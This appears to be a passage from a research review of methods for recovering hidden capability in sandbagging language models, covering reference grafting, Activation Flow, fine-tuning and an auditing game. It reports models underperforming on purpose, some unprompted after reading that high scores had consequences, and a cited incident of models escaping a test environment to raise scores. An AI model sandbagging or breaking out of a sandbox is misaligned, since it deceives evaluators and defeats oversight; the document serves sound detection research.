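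Later tests of noise have been less encouraging. In Le and colleagues' study, noise recovered between 0 and 3 per cent of the gap in eleven password-locked models. They also cite a 2025 post in which Fabien Roger found little improvement from noise when models reasoned step by step about mathematics. The difference may come from the kind of lock. Tice and colleagues' locked models imitated weaker models, whereas Le and colleagues' models with multiple-choice locks gave wrong answers on purpose.

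### How reference grafting works

Reference grafting begins with about 40 questions that the model answers twice, once honestly and once while sandbagging. For a password-locked model, the honest run includes the password. Le and colleagues record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At each layer, they take the difference in means between the two conditions and scale it to a length of 1:

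v = (μ(honest) − μ(locked)) / |μ(honest) − μ(locked)|

They then calculate where the average honest activation lies along this direction, which gives the reference coordinate:

t* = μ(honest) · v

When the model answers new questions in its locked condition, the graft replaces the activation h with

h' = h − (h · v)v + t*v

The second term removes whatever the activation had along v, and the third puts the honest value in its place. Because v has a length of 1, the new coordinate is

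h' · v = h · v − h · v + t* = t*

The graft leaves all the other dimensions unchanged. It uses the same t* for every question, so it carries no information about which answer is right. Any knowledge in the recovered answers must come from the model itself.

Le and colleagues apply the graft at up to five layers. They add layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones. This selection doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They measure recovery on questions they did not use to build the vector or choose the layers.

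Ordinary steering moves every activation by the same amount, so the result depends on where the activation started:

(h + αv) · v = h · v + α

The coordinates of locked activations vary between tokens and questions, so a fixed addition will be too small for some and too large for others. If the coordinates were all the same, adding the right amount would have exactly the same effect as a graft. Additions at several layers can also build up in the residual stream, as they probably did in Karvonen's chess networks. By contrast, a second graft along the same direction changes the coordinate only by as much as it has moved since the first.

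These differences are good reasons to expect grafting to be more reliable, but Le and colleagues' main comparison omits additive steering at the same layers with a well-chosen scale. Their results show that grafting works, but not how much of its advantage comes from setting the coordinate rather than from choosing better layers or making a larger change.

### The threshold in Qwen2.5-1.5B

In a password-locked copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the locked coordinate was −28 and the honest one was +68. Le and colleagues moved the coordinate gradually from one to the other and measured accuracy at each point. If m is the share of the distance covered, the coordinate is

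c(m) = −28 + 96m

Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply, and then levelled off. The middle of the rise was at m = 0.61, averaged over three runs, which corresponds to

c(0.61) = −28 + 96 · 0.61 ≈ +31

A common edit in this field sets the coordinate to 0, which removes the direction from the activation. Here, that covers only 28/96, or about 29 per cent, of the distance, well short of the threshold. On this model, the edit recovered an average of 34 per cent of the gap, with large differences between runs, while the graft recovered 98 per cent.

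A push along the right direction can therefore seem useless only because it is too small. For instance, adding 30 to the locked coordinate would bring it only to +2. Experimenters who tried a few small scales and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the direction was unrelated to sandbagging.

Le and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy as a sharp step, but going from 10 to 90 per cent of the full rise took about a third of the distance, or roughly 31 units of the coordinate. The threshold also explains only part of the difference between models. Setting the coordinate to 0 should work when the honest value is close to 0, but across the eleven models the size of the honest value only weakly predicted whether this edit succeeded.

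### Recovery on eleven password-locked models

The eleven models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. The table covers five of the models. Its "gap" column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the lock removed, and the table also gives the percentage of that gap recovered.

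| Model | Gap | Reference graft | Fine-tuning | Coordinate set to 0 | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98 | 102 | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96 | 92 | 68 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98 | 90 | 25 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap, and a random direction recovered 0 to 1 per cent. Values above 100 mean the edited model did slightly better than the same model with the password, which can easily happen by chance with 100 test questions. The results for setting the coordinate to 0 are less certain. For Llama-3-8B, the paper gives 68 per cent in its table but 34 per cent in its text.

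Random guessing cannot explain these recoveries. The gap for Qwen2.5-32B was 98 points, so the locked model was right at most 2 per cent of the time, and guessing would have recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

Le and colleagues repeated the test on password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. This is a useful check because Le's team did not build these locks. Grafting recovered 99 per cent of the gap in one version of Mistral-7B and 94 per cent in another, but only 44 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma result shows that the near-complete recovery on the team's own models does not extend to every password lock.

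Grafting recovered 95 to 101 per cent of the performance gap in three models from different families that had been trained by reinforcement learning to fail when an evaluation cue was present. In a variant where the model wrote a longer answer, the suppression was spread over many tokens, and grafting failed in three of four runs unless it also damaged the model's fluency.

Results on models told to underperform were less consistent. In a test of five models, grafting recovered between 24 and 100 per cent of the lost accuracy. The highest figure comes from a model whose accuracy had fallen by only 4 percentage points, so it is weak evidence. The clearest success was with Llama-3-8B. The instruction cut its accuracy from 94 to 4 per cent, and grafting recovered 91 per cent of that loss.

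Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried a different edit on four larger models told to underperform. They grouped attention heads, the transformer units that move information between tokens, by how their outputs varied together across 400 questions. Sandbagging weakened the connections within these groups. The researchers then set the outputs of the heads that had lost the most connections to zero at the last token of the prompt. In every model, this recovered more accuracy than zeroing randomly chosen heads did on average over 20 random choices, though the size of the gain varied between models. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

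### Writing code

The locked code models had learned to write correct programs when the password was present and a weak model's programs when it was missing. Le and colleagues tested the programs by running them. Their grafts recovered 92 to 105 per cent of the gap in three models specialised in code.

On Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, the graft recovered only 39 per cent, and it lowered the model's score with the password by 22 points. Such an edit would be hard to use in an evaluation, because a low score could come from either missing ability or damage from the edit. The same model had recovered fully on multiple-choice questions, so recovery on those questions is a poor predictor of recovery on longer tasks.

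In two of the three code models, setting the coordinate to 0 worked nearly as well as the graft, so Le and colleagues don't claim that code requires setting the coordinate to its honest value. They did not test harder code locks.

### Why the choice of layer matters

Tan and colleagues give a simple explanation of why the layer matters. In a sandbagging model, early layers detect the evaluation cue or the missing password and encode a signal to underperform along the sandbagging direction. A later layer uses this signal to compute an answer. Other dimensions then carry the answer to the output, so changing the sandbagging direction after this point no longer affects it.

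They compare this to an exam sheet with a sticky note in the margin that says "sandbag". Erasing the note works only after the model has finished writing it and before the model has used it to fill in an answer. For an edit at layer ℓ, the condition is

last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commitment to an answer

The range includes both ends because the edit takes place after layer ℓ has done its work and before the next layer begins.

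To estimate the last write, the researchers looked for the layer that changed the sandbagging direction most. To estimate when the model chose an answer, they ignored that direction and looked for the layer where activations leading to the same answer letter began to cluster.

The account was tested in 33 runs across three models and all three kinds of underperformance. A graft at a single layer recovered at least 70 per cent of the gap in 28 of them, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. The layer with the strongest write was a good guide to the best layer for the graft (correlation 0.84), which was one layer deeper in the median run.

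The account is less exact about where the range starts and ends. In one Llama run, the write peaked at layer 15 and the model settled on an answer near layer 22. The graft should therefore have worked from about layer 15 to 22, but it worked from layer 11 to 19. The estimates may be imprecise, or the write and the settling on an answer may each be spread over several layers.

Two of the five failed runs show how a single edit can fail. In a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, the writes continued until layer 26, but the answer began to form near layer 24. No single layer came after the writes had ended and before the answer began to form, and one graft recovered 44 per cent of the gap. Five grafts recovered 76 per cent, and grafting at every layer in the upper two thirds of the network recovered 95 per cent. In a password-locked Mistral model, the writes and the answer developed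 together over about 15 layers, and even grafting at all the upper layers recovered only 16 per cent.

Adding more grafts can also reduce recovery. In 11 of the 33 runs, editing all the upper layers recovered less than editing only the best one. Le and colleagues found the same in their locked copy of Llama-3-8B, where editing five chosen layers recovered all of the gap but editing every layer in the range recovered 45 per cent.

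### A different direction for each kind of sandbagging

For password locks, a direction built from one subject can recover answers in another. Le and colleagues built a direction from school science questions that recovered answers about hazardous biology roughly as well as one built from biology questions, though each lock had been trained on both subjects. When they moved a direction between separately trained models, recovery fell to between 48 and 76 per cent.

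Directions do not transfer well between different kinds of sandbagging. In four models, a direction built from an instruction to underperform recovered about 0 per cent of the performance gap in password-locked copies. Directions built from password-locked copies recovered little of the gap in models told to underperform, and the amount varied widely. Grafting within the same kind of sandbagging recovered 96 to 104 per cent. The password-lock direction was also nearly perpendicular to both the instruction direction and the one from reinforcement learning.

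This is evidence against premise 6. If a model uses different directions when told to fail and when trained to fail, a vector that raises its estimate of the writer's competence probably won't undo both, and may not undo either. The evidence is indirect because neither Le and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues added a skill vector to a locked model. Such a vector might still work on models that imitate weaker ones, as Maia-2 does when it plays at a low rating without using what it has detected on the board.

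An auditor may face an unfamiliar model that sandbags in an unknown way. A direction taken from the auditor's own password-locked copy would probably fail on the original model if that model had learned to underperform in a different way.

### The need for honest examples

Reference grafting needs activations from the same model when it is answering honestly. With a password-locked model, the researchers get these by entering the password. An auditor who had the password could unlock the model directly and wouldn't need the graft.

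The method would help an auditor who could get a model to answer honestly on a few harmless questions but not on dangerous ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, just two pairs of honest and locked activations recovered 97 per cent of the gap, and five pairs recovered all of it. Le and colleagues also recovered about 90 per cent of the gap on hazardous knowledge using a handful of honest examples from school science. When they estimated the direction without the password, they recovered only about 28 per cent.

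Tan and colleagues also ran the locked model on the password once, stored the keys and values that its attention computed, and inserted them into later runs on questions without a password. The model recovered fully, which is unsurprising because the calculation is mathematically the same as having the password in the prompt.

An incorrect password with different digits worked just as well as the correct one. The same mathematics implies that typing the incorrect password would also have unlocked the model. These locks therefore respond to anything similar enough to the password, so they are easier to open by accident than a normal password check. A model that sandbags without being trained or told to might have no such trigger.

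Locks that researchers have trained specifically to resist elicitation defeat reference grafts.

### Replacing honest examples with correct answers

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, build a direction without honest activations. The method needs a set of questions with known answers and access to the model's internals. It works on four-option questions in five steps:

1. Run the sandbagging model on the labelled questions and record its score for each answer letter.
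2. Set a target for each question in which the correct letter scores 5 units higher than the best wrong one.
3. Calculate how small changes to the residual stream at one layer would change all of these scores.
4. Move the activations towards the targets in 40 small steps, adding the same vector to every question.
5. Use the resulting activations in place of honest ones in a reference graft.

The third and fourth steps involve a choice among many vectors that would reach the targets, because there are only 160 scores to match (40 questions with four letters each) but at least 3,584 dimensions to adjust. Following all the required changes exactly led to overfitting, with 92 per cent accuracy on the labelled questions but only 61 per cent on new ones. Using only the five combinations of changes with the strongest effect on the scores worked better, with 84 per cent accuracy on the labelled questions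 and 85 per cent on new ones.

Those averages come from six locked models, three told to underperform and three with a password lock. Before the edit, their average accuracy on new questions was 5 per cent. It was 88 per cent after fine-tuning on the same 40 questions, and 92 per cent when the models answered honestly. As shares of the gap, the results are

R(Activation Flow) = (85 − 5) / (92 − 5) ≈ 0.92

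R(fine-tuning) = (88 − 5) / (92 − 5) ≈ 0.95

The 40 labels could not have taught the models enough science to explain this. Each label is one of four letters and holds at most 2 bits, so together they contain at most 80 bits. The models must already have been able to answer most of the questions correctly.

*Activation Flow* therefore needs correct answers instead of honest examples. Evaluators have these answers for multiple-choice tests, but open-ended tasks, such as writing a large program or planning an experiment, often have no single correct answer. The researchers did not test such tasks. On the password-locked Mistral model, more labels also improved accuracy on new questions, from 31 per cent with 4 labelled questions to 72 per cent with 40.

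On the same model, a single-layer graft built from honest activations reached only 2 per cent accuracy, so the new method can work where the original one fails. The new method's directions were also nearly perpendicular to the honest ones, even in models where both methods worked. Since nearly perpendicular directions can unlock the same model, the angle between directions is weak evidence that two kinds of sandbagging work differently, and a failure of directions to transfer is better evidence.

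It is also unclear whether the new direction reverses the model's decision to underperform or bypasses it and produces the right answer another way. Either would do for measuring ability, but the difference matters for detecting sandbagging, because a vector that pushes towards correct answers might also raise an honest model's score.

### Fine-tuning as the standard

Fine-tuning is the standard the edits have to match. In Le and colleagues' eleven models, it recovered 90 to 103 per cent of the gap, about the same as grafting. The main practical advantage of fine-tuning is that it needs only correct answers. However, it changes the weights and provides little evidence of where in the network the suppression occurs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuning in *Activation Flow* adjusted about 10 million numbers, while the graft used 3,584.

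*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic, provides the strongest test of fine-tuning. One team trained five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, two of which sandbagged on some tests. It also gave some models harmless but suspicious habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the first had trained them.

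With only prompts, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one model out of five correctly. It missed a sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. The task was difficult partly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked like ordinary lack of ability. The probes correctly warned about one sandbagger, but the harmless habits also triggered them.

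Fine-tuning restored performance much better. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance, while training on demonstrations from other tests, where the models were not sandbagging, did not. But training on the test itself also raised the scores of some harmless models, and the second team still classified only two of the five correctly.

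A model's score can rise after fine-tuning even if it was not holding back, because the demonstration may have taught it the expected format or led it to use a method it would not otherwise have used. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging before a test, though it cannot reliably identify which models were sandbagging. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals.

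After the game, the researchers tried further methods, including a form of noise injection that showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that noise would have helped the second team win. By then they already knew which models were sandbagging, which makes any method look better than it would in a real audit.

### Sandbagging that researchers did not train

Evidence that models sandbag without being trained or directly told to comes mostly from artificial situations. Tice and colleagues adapted their Mistral Large experiment from work by Meinke and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 underperformed after reading that high scores would have unwelcome consequences. These are older models, and the experimenters gave them the reason to underperform. The results show that a model can sandbag without being told to, but not how often models do so in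 real evaluations.

Tan and colleagues cite a more recent incident, from July 2026, as a reason to study misbehaviour during evaluations. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and gained access to part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to an analysis they cite, the models were trying to get a higher score, so the incident is not an example of sandbagging.

Reference grafting has not been tested on sandbagging that arises by itself. Such sandbagging might not follow a single direction, or it might develop over a long chain of reasoning instead of just before an answer letter. Grafting already worked less well on longer answers in models trained by reinforcement learning.

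Researchers could test this with the Mistral Large experiment, which has two versions of the developer's note, one saying that a high score would prevent deployment and the other that a low score would. They could build a direction from the difference between the model's activations under the two notes, then apply the graft to new problems while the model reads the note that discourages high scores. They would also need to apply the graft with the other note, to check that it doesn't raise the score when the model has no reason to hold back.
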